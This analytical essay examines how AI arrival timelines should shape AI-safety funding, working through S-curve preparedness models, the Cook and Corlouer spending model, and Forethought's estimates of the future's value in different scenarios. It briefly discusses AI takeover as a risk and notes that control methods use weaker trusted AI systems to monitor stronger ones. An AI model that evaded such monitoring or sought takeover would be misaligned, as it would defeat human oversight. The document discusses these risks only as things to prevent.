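| 10 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

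If preparedness would be 1 in a fast world and 4 in a slow one, the same small gain in preparedness is worth eleven times as much in the slow world. If it would be 8 in the slow world, the gain is worth only 2.6 times as much, and at 10 it is worth less than half as much. Because the curve is symmetrical, a donor who thinks the two worlds are equally likely will find the slow world a better target only if the chance of failure there is greater than the chance of success in the fast world. Someone who expects governments and companies to have nearly solved the problem by 2045 therefore can't use this argument, even if the fast world looks hopeless.

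These limits depend on how likely each world is. A donor who thinks a fast world is 80% likely should prefer the slow world only if preparedness there would be between about 2.5 and 7.5, which means a chance of success between 8% and 92%.

Some people avoid the S-curve by measuring progress in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a lot. On the curve above, log odds equal S − 5, so each unit of preparedness adds one. Log odds can help an optimist and a pessimist agree on how useful a project is, but they are a bad way to choose between worlds, because going from 1 to 2 adds three percentage points to the chance of success, while going from 4 to 5 adds 23.

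### How hopeless is hopeless enough?

The example assumes that a dollar buys the same gain in preparedness in both worlds, but it buys less where others are already spending heavily. Suppose preparedness rises with the logarithm of total effort x, so that a dollar adds to it in proportion to 1/x. The S-curve is only 14 times as steep at its steepest point as at S = 1. If the slow world gets more than 14 times the effort, a donor who thinks the worlds are equally likely should still aim at the fast one. If q is the chance of success in a fast world, a small gain in preparedness is worth at most about 1/(4q) times as much in a slow world as in the fast one. That limit is roughly 2.8 for a 10% chance of success (where the approximation is a little low), 25 for 1% and 250 for 0.1%. In the earlier example of a field growing 25% a year, a 20-year world got 28 times the effort of a five-year world.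 The S-curve can outweigh that difference only if the chance of success in the fast world is below about 0.9%.

Few people can be sure of such a low figure, and a little doubt changes the answer. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that preparedness in a fast world would be −2, which gives a 0.1% chance of success, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are wrong and it would be 4. The average value of a small gain in preparedness is then 0.0205 per unit, more than twenty times what it would be without the doubt, and nearly all of that value comes from the 10% chance.

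Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, warns in his dialogue against planning around hopeful assumptions. One character wants to assume that the expert is wrong, because otherwise there is no way to win. The expert can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but thinks doing it repeatedly is madness, because the probabilities multiply. A donor who assumes slow progress (a one-in-five chance), fairly easy alignment (one in three) and cooperative governments (one in three) is planning for a world with about a 2% chance of existing. A donor who uses the p × m formula avoids this mistake, provided p reflects all three assumptions.

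Jeffrey Ladish's 2022 essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is more sympathetic to this kind of planning. "Playing to your outs" comes from card games, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish warns against counting on one unlikely scheme and says people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs. One reader objected that people in real life, unlike card players, can't list their outs, and added that if one of the outs is that the next few turns will go less badly than feared, a player does better to weigh every possibility in the ordinary way. Slow AI progress is an out of that kind, and so is a fast world that turns out to be less hopeless than it looks.

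### The Cook and Corlouer model

A donor who can save money has to decide when to spend it as well as which world to aim at. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the timing decision using an S-curve. In the model, a single funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence, and invests the rest.

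The model keeps track of three stocks. M is money. R is research, which includes knowledge, skilled people and safe models. I is influence, the degree of control that the funder's side has over how others develop AGI. With the best-guess inputs filled in, the yearly changes are

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are the year's spending on research and influence. The invested money grows at rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.

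The exponents on spending produce diminishing returns within each year. Doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the year's new research, so a budget spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in one. This is how the model represents the claim that slow progress leaves more time to use money effectively.

The last terms represent depreciation. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI changes, a half-life of about 23 years. Influence loses 25% a year, a half-life of under three years, because new developers appear and old contacts stop mattering. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. The factor c(t) falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, so a unit of influence ends up costing 50 times what it did in 2015.

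Research and influence combine into preparedness:

S = [γR^0.3 + (1 − γ)I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

The weight γ sets how much research matters relative to influence. The exponent 0.3 makes the two imperfect substitutes, so a funder with plenty of research and almost no influence is still badly prepared. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is then

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l is the steepness of the curve. Cook and Corlouer's technical description leaves out the reciprocal and gives Q as 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)). That can't be right, because it is always greater than one and falls as preparedness rises. Their simplified version of the model has the correct form.

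The funder chooses the spending schedule that makes U as large as possible:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. The 2% discount rate covers the risk that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. A commenter on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was far too high for this risk, and a lower rate would favour spending more slowly.

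The model doesn't have increasing returns to money, even though it includes an S-curve. Cook and Corlouer varied only the funder's starting budget.

| Starting money | U | Gain per extra $1 billion since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 | – |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.13 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 0.06 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 0.01 |

Each extra billion helps less than the one before, probably because returns diminish within each year and because U averages over many arrival dates. At small budgets, though, returns fall more slowly than under the 1/x rule, which would cut them about tenfold from row to row.

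### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend per year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
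| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% or 6.5% |

All of these rates come from guesses made in 2022. Cook, who estimated the model's inputs, about 40 in all, reported spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The article is also inconsistent about the hard 2050 case, with 5% in one passage, 6.5% in another and an implied 9% in a third. Still, nearly every rate was well above the 3% or less that funders were spending at the time.

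The hard row is the most relevant to the hopelessness argument and partly contradicts it. If AGI is likely to come early, a hard problem is a reason to spend faster, because the funder won't have time to use its savings later. If AGI is likely to come late, a hard problem is a reason to save until the money can push preparedness up the steep part of the curve. But timing matters less when success is unlikely. The best schedule raises U by 38% in the easy 2030 case, 12% in the hard 2030 case and less than 2% in the hard 2050 case, compared with spending 4% a year forever.

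When Cook allows for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs at once, the best rates fall to 4% to 6% a year for a constant plan, and to about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards for a two-stage plan, though he used few samples.

Dickens got lower spending rates from a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. His funder sets its spending once a decade, and doesn't know how much research is needed or when AGI will come. The best rate is about 5% a year in the first decade if the median arrival is ten years away, and peaks at about 3% a year if the median is 2050. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for the first fifty years. Much of the gap between the two models seems to arise because Dickens's funder can still do good with money left over after AGI, while Cook and Corlouer's cares only about success. When Dickens made leftover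 money worthless, the funder spent much faster, and in some conditions spent everything at once.

### When to bet on the less likely world

A funder who expects AGI soon might still save for a late arrival. Cook and Corlouer found that this was only occasionally the best plan, and that it needed several conditions to hold together:

- The chance of success is very low now, but rises steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades.
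- The discount rate is low.
- Influence doesn't get much more expensive over time, or doesn't matter much.

In their example, the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the chance of success if it arrived immediately is 0.1%, and the discount rate is 0.5%. A small gain in preparedness is then worth 250 times as much at the middle of the curve as at the start. If the funder can never reach the steep part of the curve, the case for waiting disappears, and a steady rate of spending is best.

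The reverse bet is to spend quickly even though AGI will probably come late. It makes sense when the discount rate is very high, or when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. The example for this bet assumes a median arrival of 2050 and medium difficulty. Cook and Corlouer think it deserves more study, because now is the only time a funder can bet on early arrival.

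The better bet therefore depends a good deal on what the money buys. Influence over AI companies and governments probably fades faster than research does, so the S-curve is a better reason to save for research than to put off policy work. The S-curve may also be a reason to fund training now. In Dickens's model, everyone should train others until 2050 if safety work has only 1% of the labour it needs, training makes the workforce grow 20% a year, and the median arrival date is 2050. This plan would be useless in a fast world.

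Cook and Corlouer's alternative model has a similar trade-off. The funder has a growing stock of people, skills and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median arrival year is 2030, the funder should use up 5% to 10% of the stock each year, compared with at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. In every case, spending is heaviest after the most likely arrival year, because the stock grows faster than the chance of arrival falls. The same forum commenter found this very counterintuitive and wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model. Spending most heavily this late is in effect a bet on late arrival, and it depends on assuming that the community's capacity keeps growing by at least 20% a year.

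### What a better forecast is worth

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) uses the model to measure how much is lost when a forecast is wrong. It compares a short forecast (median 2027) to Metaculus's forecast at the time (median 2039). The table shows U for each combination at medium difficulty.

| Funder's plan | If the short forecast is right | If the Metaculus forecast is right |
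|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best schedule for the Metaculus forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who wrongly trusts the Metaculus forecast would gain 20% by switching, and one who wrongly trusts the short forecast would gain 35%. Cook's summary gives the larger gain to the first funder, but the detailed results and the rest of the article agree with the table. Spending too early is a worse mistake than spending too late, so a funder who had to pick one of the two schedules should pick the fast one only if the short forecast has more than about a 56% chance of being right.

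Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast changes the best spending schedule very little, so a funder with mixed views has little to gain from refining them. Forecasting research is most useful to people who are nearly certain, especially those who are spending quickly because they are nearly certain that AI will come soon.

### The work of outsiders

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of outside research, especially for people who expect late arrival. The equation for R includes only research the funder pays for. They think this omission is roughly harmless if outsiders do little research, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a great deal.

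Outsiders matter most in slow worlds, where their work can make the funder's money either more or less valuable. In the worked example, suppose the funder alone could bring preparedness to 1 in a fast world and 4 in a slow one. If outsiders add 6 in the slow world, preparedness reaches 10, and a further small gain is worth less than half of what it is worth in the fast world. But suppose the funder alone could only reach 1 in the slow world as well. If outsiders add 3, preparedness reaches 4 and the funder's contribution becomes eleven times as valuable. On an S-curve, unlike a logarithmic one, other people's work can make a donor's money more useful, as long as that work doesn't nearly finish the job.

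The model can include outsiders only crudely. One option is to let the research stock grow by itself, but it then grows exponentially and soon becomes enormous. Another is to raise the discount rate to reflect the chance that someone else solves the problem. If that chance is 5% a year, the total discount rate is 7%, and success in 15 years counts for 35% as much as success today, compared with 74% at the usual 2%. This makes saving for a slow world much less attractive. Cook and Corlouer suggest adding a separate term for outside research, but the published model doesn't have one.

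The model also assumes that the funder can't affect when AGI arrives, so it leaves out spending aimed at delay. But a low chance of success in fast worlds widens the gap between V_slow and V_fast, which makes that spending more valuable.

### The 2022 inputs today

| Input | In the 2022 model | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival of AGI on Metaculus | 2040 | October 2032 |
| Money for AI risk | $4 billion | About $17 billion from Anthropic's founders alone, if 15% of their pledge goes to AI risk |
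| Main foundation's yearly spending on AI risk | $80 million (2021) | Over $1 billion in commitments (expected for 2026) |
| Outside research | Left out | Over 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022 |

The model's 2030 median was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. The Metaculus median is now six years away and Ord's is twelve, so the 2030 column is the closest match for both. The best rate also depends on the money, research and influence a funder already has, so a funder can't just copy that column's rates of 25% to 35%. With ten times the starting money, the model's funder spends at a much higher rate to reach the steep part of the curve quickly.

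The 15% in the table is the share that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the effective altruism community's wealth in 2022, and Anthropic's founders may well choose a different one. The old figure was also less solid than it looked, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a month later. The main version of the model assumes that money grows smoothly, so its results are of little use to a funder whose wealth could fall by half in a week. Today's donors face a similar risk with their AI stock.

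The growth in outside research weakens the 2022 case for saving, because in the model, the funder's money is the only source of progress. How much it weakens the case depends on the chance of success, and people still disagree about that as much as they did in 2022. Someone who thinks alignment is mostly solved would put slow worlds on the flat top of the curve, where more money does little, while someone who shares Bourgon's view may think that even 2,000 papers a year leave a slow world near the bottom.

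AI labour may change the model most. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a final period when the funder knows AGI is close. A six-month alarm during which the funder can spend 10% of its money raises U by 36%, and a one-year alarm with 20% raises it by 56%. They assumed money would buy very little research in that period, so doubling the budget would add only about 3.5%. Anthropic's August 2026 study casts doubt on that assumption, at least for well-defined problems. If funders can buy large amounts of AI labour just before AGI arrives, money saved for the end could do much more than the model assumes, which would make fast worlds less hopeless.

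## What success is worth in each world

So far, averting catastrophe has counted equally in fast and slow worlds. But the opening formula for the value of a dollar includes the good that solving the whole problem would do, and that good may differ between worlds. If humans keep control of AI and a dictator then uses it to rule the planet for centuries, preventing an AI takeover does less good than it would in a freer world. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill make this point in Forethought's January 2026 note, as part of their case for funders to lean towards longer timelines than researchers do.

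### Two ways to improve the future

Taylor and MacAskill measure the future on a scale from 0, its value after an AI takeover, to 1, the best that humanity could achieve. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. A project can then help in two ways:

takeover impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b

trajectory impact = P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The subscript b marks what would happen without the project, and x marks what happens with it. Research on keeping AI under control mostly has takeover impact, and work to prevent AI-assisted coups mostly has trajectory impact. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, adds takeover impact and trajectory impact to get a project's total effect. This assumes that nobody can improve the future that follows a takeover.

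Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.2. A grant that cuts takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A grant that raises K from 0.20 to 0.21 gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times as much. This is a strong reason to fund work on the quality of the future if the two gains are equally hard to achieve, which nobody has shown.

Takeover impact is largest in worlds where K is high, so a donor who funds alignment research should care how well the future would go without a takeover. Trajectory impact is largest in worlds where P is high, because a better constitution for the age of AI is useless if AI has already taken over.

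### What changes if AI arrives later

Forethought compares scenarios in which AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world would look much as it does today, with governments and most industries still making little use of AI. One of the current American front-runners would very likely be the first to automate its research. In the 2035 scenario, AI at least as good as today's would have had about a decade to spread, and China would have a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead.

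Institutions would have more time in the later scenarios, especially if takeoff is also slower. Governments would get more warning of each problem and could use human-level AI systems to address it. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent once they saw them coming. It lists wars and pandemics first, then extreme concentration of power, damage to people's shared ability to work out what is true, and corruption of their values. People would also understand the situation better after another eight to eighteen years of science, philosophy and research on institutional design.

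As AI spreads before takeoff, AI tools might help officials make better decisions, but AI-generated misinformation might make agreement harder. More people might become able to make biological weapons, but defences against them could also improve. Forethought weakly expects the overall effect to be good.

Waiting is also dangerous. AI might make engineered pandemics more likely for years before superintelligence helps to prevent them, and war between great powers may be especially likely in the run-up to superintelligence. If this period lasts eighteen years longer, there is more time for something to go wrong.

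China is more likely to lead if AI comes late, because it will have had time to make advanced chips at home and its companies will have had time to overtake Western ones. A late takeoff would probably also depend more on building chip plants, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly. Forethought considers China's better chance of leading a disadvantage of late AI because it thinks a Chinese victory would be more likely to leave a handful of people in charge of the world.

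People who work on AI safety would probably have less influence too. Many now work at or with the leading AI companies. They would find it harder to reach the people running a government project, and harder still if the project were Chinese.

### The estimate, factor by factor

Taylor and MacAskill each put numbers on K for the three scenarios. They assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a "near-best" one, so that a merely comfortable future counts for little. Four things then have to go right in the century or so after AI arrives:

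1. No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe, such as a war or a pandemic, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation's prospects.
3. Enough of the people with power start out with values that careful reflection would turn into near-best ones.
4. People do reflect well, without fixing their values too early or falling for false but compelling ideas, and groups that want different things manage to strike bargains.

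Each probability is conditional on humanity avoiding an AI takeover and on the earlier steps going right, so K is the product of all four. Taylor and MacAskill also include the chance of a near-best future if all this goes well, but set it to 1 in every scenario because they have no strong view on how it varies.

| What has to go right | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
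|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among the powerful | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K (product of the four) | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

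Taylor and MacAskill both put K highest in 2035. Using rounded products, Forethought calculates that averting a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought gives K as 0.14 in Taylor's 2045 scenario, but the four factors multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this lowers Taylor's ratio of K in 2035 to K in 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75, and the ratio of 2027 to 2045 from 1.5 to 1.34. MacAskill's K is almost the same in 2027 and 2045.

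The first row shows how the China argument works. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate every rival, in 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively. The American chances are 85%, 55% and 35%. If China wins, Taylor thinks there is about a 50% chance that power ends up in very few hands. If the United States wins, the risk is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a slower takeoff makes a coup harder. For 2027, the total risk is

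0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237

which leaves the 76% in the table. The same sum gives 79.5% for 2035 and 72.5% for 2045, a little below the 75% that Taylor entered. So a later arrival makes an American coup less likely, but by 2045 the larger chance of a Chinese victory has cancelled the gain.

Forethought calls the growing influence of authoritarian governments the main thing that lowers K on longer timelines. Taylor's own numbers support this only in part. The lead of 2035 over 2045 is the product of four ratios, one for each row:

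1.07 × 1.01 × 1.18 × 1.38 = 1.75

The largest comes from reflection, where Taylor worries about what AI would do to people's ideas and values over a long period. If a Chinese victory carried no more risk of extreme concentration than an American one, and the other rows stayed the same, Taylor's K for 2045 would rise to 0.197, still below the 0.219 for 2027. China also affects the lower rows, but its effect there is hard to determine. MacAskill thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power if China wins, but he also considers the possibility that a society might need state control of information to survive a flood of persuasive AI-made ideas.

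### How easily the ranking flips

Taylor describes the numbers in three of the four rows as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. Before the exercise, both thought K was likely to be higher on longer timelines, because worlds with short timelines seemed chaotic. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

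The next table shows how low each 2035 factor would have to be, with everything else unchanged, for the 2027 and 2035 results to be equal.

| 2035 factor | Taylor's guess | Taylor's break-even | MacAskill's guess | MacAskill's break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 80% | 61% | 86.5% | 55% |
| No other catastrophe | 96% | 73% | 97% | 62% |
| Good enough values among the powerful | 65% | 50% | 19.5% | 12.5% |
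| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 55% | 42% | 41.6% | 27% |

Guesses about the values of whoever holds power in 2035 could easily be wrong by 15 points. Smaller errors could also erase 2035's advantage if all four of Taylor's factors for that year were about 6.5% too high, so that 80% should have been 75% and 55% should have been 51%. The order of 2027 and 2045 is even less certain, because MacAskill's 2045 scenario would match 2027 if its reflection factor rose by 1.5 points.

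Catastrophes between 2027 and 2035 are unlikely to reverse the ranking. Taylor's second row falls over those years by an amount equivalent to an extra risk of about 0.1% a year, and MacAskill's by about 0.2%. For success to be worth as much in 2027 as in 2035, the extra risk would have to be about 3.4% a year on Taylor's numbers and 5.6% on MacAskill's. Someone who expects a major war over AI in the 2030s might believe the risk is that high, but it is more than 25 times what either of them assumed.

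What counts as a good future matters more. If a donor would be happy with any future that avoids both catastrophe and rule by a tiny group, only the first two rows count. Then 2035 is better than 2027 by a factor of only 1.04 on Taylor's numbers and 1.06 on MacAskill's. The larger ratios apply to people who think a near-best future is enormously better than a fairly good one, a view that many longtermist philosophers hold but most taxpayers probably don't.

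Even the largest of these ratios is below two. At the growth rates Forethought considers plausible, a 20-year world gets about 9 to 42 times as much safety work from now on as a five-year one, so crowding can matter much more to a donor than the value of the future. Forethought thinks its lasting contribution is the principle that K belongs in the calculation. I would go further and say the numbers shouldn't decide any grant.

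### Why workers and funders should lean different ways

Forethought's advice that experienced workers should lean towards short timelines, and funders towards 2035, rests on what is scarce in each world.

Under the 1/x rule, an already trained researcher's effect is roughly proportional to their share of all the safety work done before AI arrives. If AI companies automate their research after one more year, the researcher contributes one year of work out of about 1,100, based on the 2025 headcount. If automation takes nine years and the field grows by 25% a year, the researcher contributes nine years out of about 28,000. The share is 2.9 times as large in the short scenario, well above the 1.3 to 1.5 times needed to offset the higher value of the 2035 future. If the field grows by only 10% a year, the share is 1.5 times as large and the choice is close, with 2035 the better option if the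 researcher would become much better at the job over those nine years.

New researchers take years to train, so in the short scenario much of the extra money would go on bidding for people who already work in the field. Over nine years, it could train new researchers and start new organisations. A slower takeoff would also give funders more time to pay for AI researchers.

Events since January partly support the split. Coefficient Giving has committed money at several times its earlier rate and says that it lacks people more than projects, as Forethought's argument predicts. But Anthropic's automated researchers did well on clearly defined problems and cost far less per hour than people, so money may buy more labour in a fast world than Forethought assumed. Forethought's argument also concerns tens of billions of dollars. A donor with $100,000 who knows a good researcher about to leave the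 field for lack of a salary can buy a year of skilled work immediately, and so should think more like a worker.

### Work on the quality of the future

For projects with trajectory impact, such as preventing coups or helping societies reason well, Forethought tentatively recommends a focus on 2045. The future can only benefit from this work if humans are still in control, and Forethought thinks the probability of that, P, is higher on longer timelines. More people and money will have gone into safety by then. A slower takeoff also helps because the most promising methods of control use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, help train them and protect critical systems from them. These methods work less well if each generation of AI is far more capable than the last.

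Forethought is unsure whether the other factor, the achievable rise in K, is larger or smaller on longer timelines. With more time, people would have more resources and a better idea of what to do, since researchers have studied some of the main threats, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years. But they would have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate P, and the strength of their recommendation depends on it. P can't exceed 100%, so a longer timeline can multiply the value of an improvement by at most 1/P, with P taken from the 2027 scenario. If humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding takeover in that scenario, the same improvement could be up to twice as valuable in 2045. If the chance is 90%, the gain is at most 11%, and even a modest loss of influence would outweigh it.

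The two factors also affect whether delay is worth paying for. The expected value of a world is P × K, so on Taylor's numbers, moving AI's arrival from 2027 to 2045 is an improvement only if P rises by more than 34%, which is impossible if P is already above 75% for a 2027 arrival. On both authors' numbers, moving the arrival to 2035 is an improvement as long as P doesn't fall. But these figures average over every reason AI might come late, and a delay agreed between Washington and Beijing would probably carry less risk of one side dominating the other.

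### Replies

One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note thought that the community gave medium and long timelines far too little priority, perhaps because of social biases. A week before the note came out, Ord had proposed a similar statement in the thread *Propose a debate topic*, that effective altruists aren't giving enough weight to longer timelines. For its March debate, the Forum instead chose the question of whether a world where AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings (Tremlett, 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*). That is also a question about K.

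Oscar Delaney, who commented on drafts of the note, accepts the argument about the quality of the future and the caveat about China, but slightly favors planning for shorter timelines. His *What timelines to act on* suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which on Ord's would be about 2033. One of his reasons is that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining risk probably lies in worlds where AI comes unusually early. He would also divide workers further, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs focusing on very short timelines and school students on long ones, even if they all share a forecast.

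Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He argues that riskier worlds usually offer more leverage, and that work aimed at short timelines transfers better to long ones than the reverse. He has the most sympathy for an objection close to Forethought's, that much of the work should aim at better futures and that longer timelines offer more leverage for that work. He disagrees with both claims but says he is very uncertain.

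The clearest numbers on this side come from *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026). It starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which puts 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. tlevin then multiplies the early share by 3 and the late share by a third, because one person can do more when fewer others are involved. After rescaling, 44% of the weight falls before 2029 and 13% after 2036. tlevin adapted the multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a funder's internal 2024 survey, and says they may be totally wrong.

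Applying Taylor's ratios to the same calculation divides the early weight by 1.31 and the late weight by 1.75. The shares are then 40% before 2029, 52% from 2029 to 2036 and 9% later. This may count the value of the future twice, since Greenblatt's 40% for the years after 2036 presumably already reflects decisions about how to use AI well. But the ratios only lower the early share from about 44% to 40%, while removing tlevin's multipliers would lower it to 15%.

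## Choosing grants without knowing which world it is

Donors have to choose grants before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive, and forecasts change too often for donors to rely on them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video around February about why many AI experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates.

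Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because nobody is likely to know the date until events are under way, and by then only blunt measures will be left. Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. On that forecast, a donor who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of choosing the wrong one.

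### Why slow worlds are not a reason to wait

Even if money does more good when AI progress is slow, the best time to spend it depends on the project. If a project takes L years to have an effect and AI arrives in year T, the donor has to start it by year T − L. If AI arrives in year nine, a seven-year training programme has to start by year two. A two-year policy project can wait until year seven, when the donor will know much more about who is in power and what AI looks like. So a donor who expects slow progress can hold money meant for short projects, but should spend money meant for long ones early.

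Economists have found something similar for companies. In the model from *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, more uncertainty makes a firm hold back if its project is quick to build. If the project takes long enough and uncertainty is already high, more uncertainty makes the firm willing to invest at a lower profit. A firm that waits for a boom before starting a slow project may finish after the boom is over. The comparison is loose, because the model is about profits, and a donor can't sell a half-finished training programme.

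Delaney makes the opposite point about quick projects, arguing that a donor who wrongly plans for early AI has time to make a new plan, while one who wrongly plans for late AI does not. The argument rests on option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community-building, which takes years of successive steps that nobody can rush at the end. That exception covers much of what donors would want to fund if AI progress is slow.

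His other considerations point both ways. People can target their work better if AI comes early, for the reason Ord called nearsightedness. But many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years, and a later American government may listen to them more than Trump's does.

A reader of Delaney's essay wanted a table that applied general points like these to specific kinds of work. In the table below, the middle column follows Delaney and Forethought, and the last column is a rough judgement.

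| Kind of work | When it is most useful | Cost of starting later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | AI arrives very soon | Low |
| Detailed plans that use today's safety techniques | AI arrives soon | Low, since the techniques will change anyway |
| American government policy | Almost any arrival date | Moderate, since contacts take time to build |
| Policy in China and in middle-sized powers | AI arrives later | High |
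| Building the AI safety community | AI arrives later | High |

### What late arrival does for long projects

Ord lists the kinds of work that take several years to produce results: founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, foundational research, a PhD, a big career change, rising through a government or a large institution, and training students. Over three years, quicker options do more good than most of these, but over longer periods some of these do extremely well. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

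Toby Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Afterwards he thought there was no time to write another. He now considers that a mistake, because the chance of a new book coming too late would reduce its expected value by only a fifth.

That figure weights all arrival dates equally, without accounting for how neglected AI safety is now. Suppose a given effort does four times as much good in a fast world because few others are contributing. The one-in-five chance of a fast world then carries as much weight (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) as the four-in-five chance of a later arrival (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). A book that comes too late to help in the fast world therefore loses half its expected value instead of a fifth.

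Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says a five-year project could lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still easily be the best choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. But few projects are that much better, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones are. Giving What We Can and *The Precipice* are Ord's own successes, but many more movements and books have gone nowhere.

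He also thinks people avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete. Cotton-Barratt thought fear of looking silly kept people from preparing for early AI. Both could be right, so a donor shouldn't treat the prospect of embarrassment as evidence that AI will come early or late.

Long projects also have to work in a different world. If AI arrives in 2035, an American president two terms from now will be in office. Ord suggests that by then:

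- export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own;
- China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips;
- unemployment may have reached double digits, which could make voters far keener on regulating AI.

In the interview he adds that national or international projects may have displaced today's companies. A European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away.

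Ord advises relying less on the details of today's world, and being slower to compromise one's values to please whoever runs companies and governments now. For a funder, this favours teaching people skills they could use under any government over buying access to a particular minister. One grant can pay for both, but only the skills are likely to be worth much in 2035.

### Does work for early AI carry over?

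The strongest case for concentrating on fast worlds is that the work would still be useful if AI progress turned out to be slow. Greenblatt argued in reply to Ord that fast-world work should do little harm in slow worlds, and should transfer to them better than slow-world work would to fast ones. Multiplier, the Coefficient Giving newsletter that published tlevin's post, says one reason for the difference is that researchers preparing for late AI have to guess how people will build it, and may guess wrong. Forethought partly agrees with Greenblatt, since direct work for early AI creates a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But it warns that donors can't always put off work for late AI without losing something.

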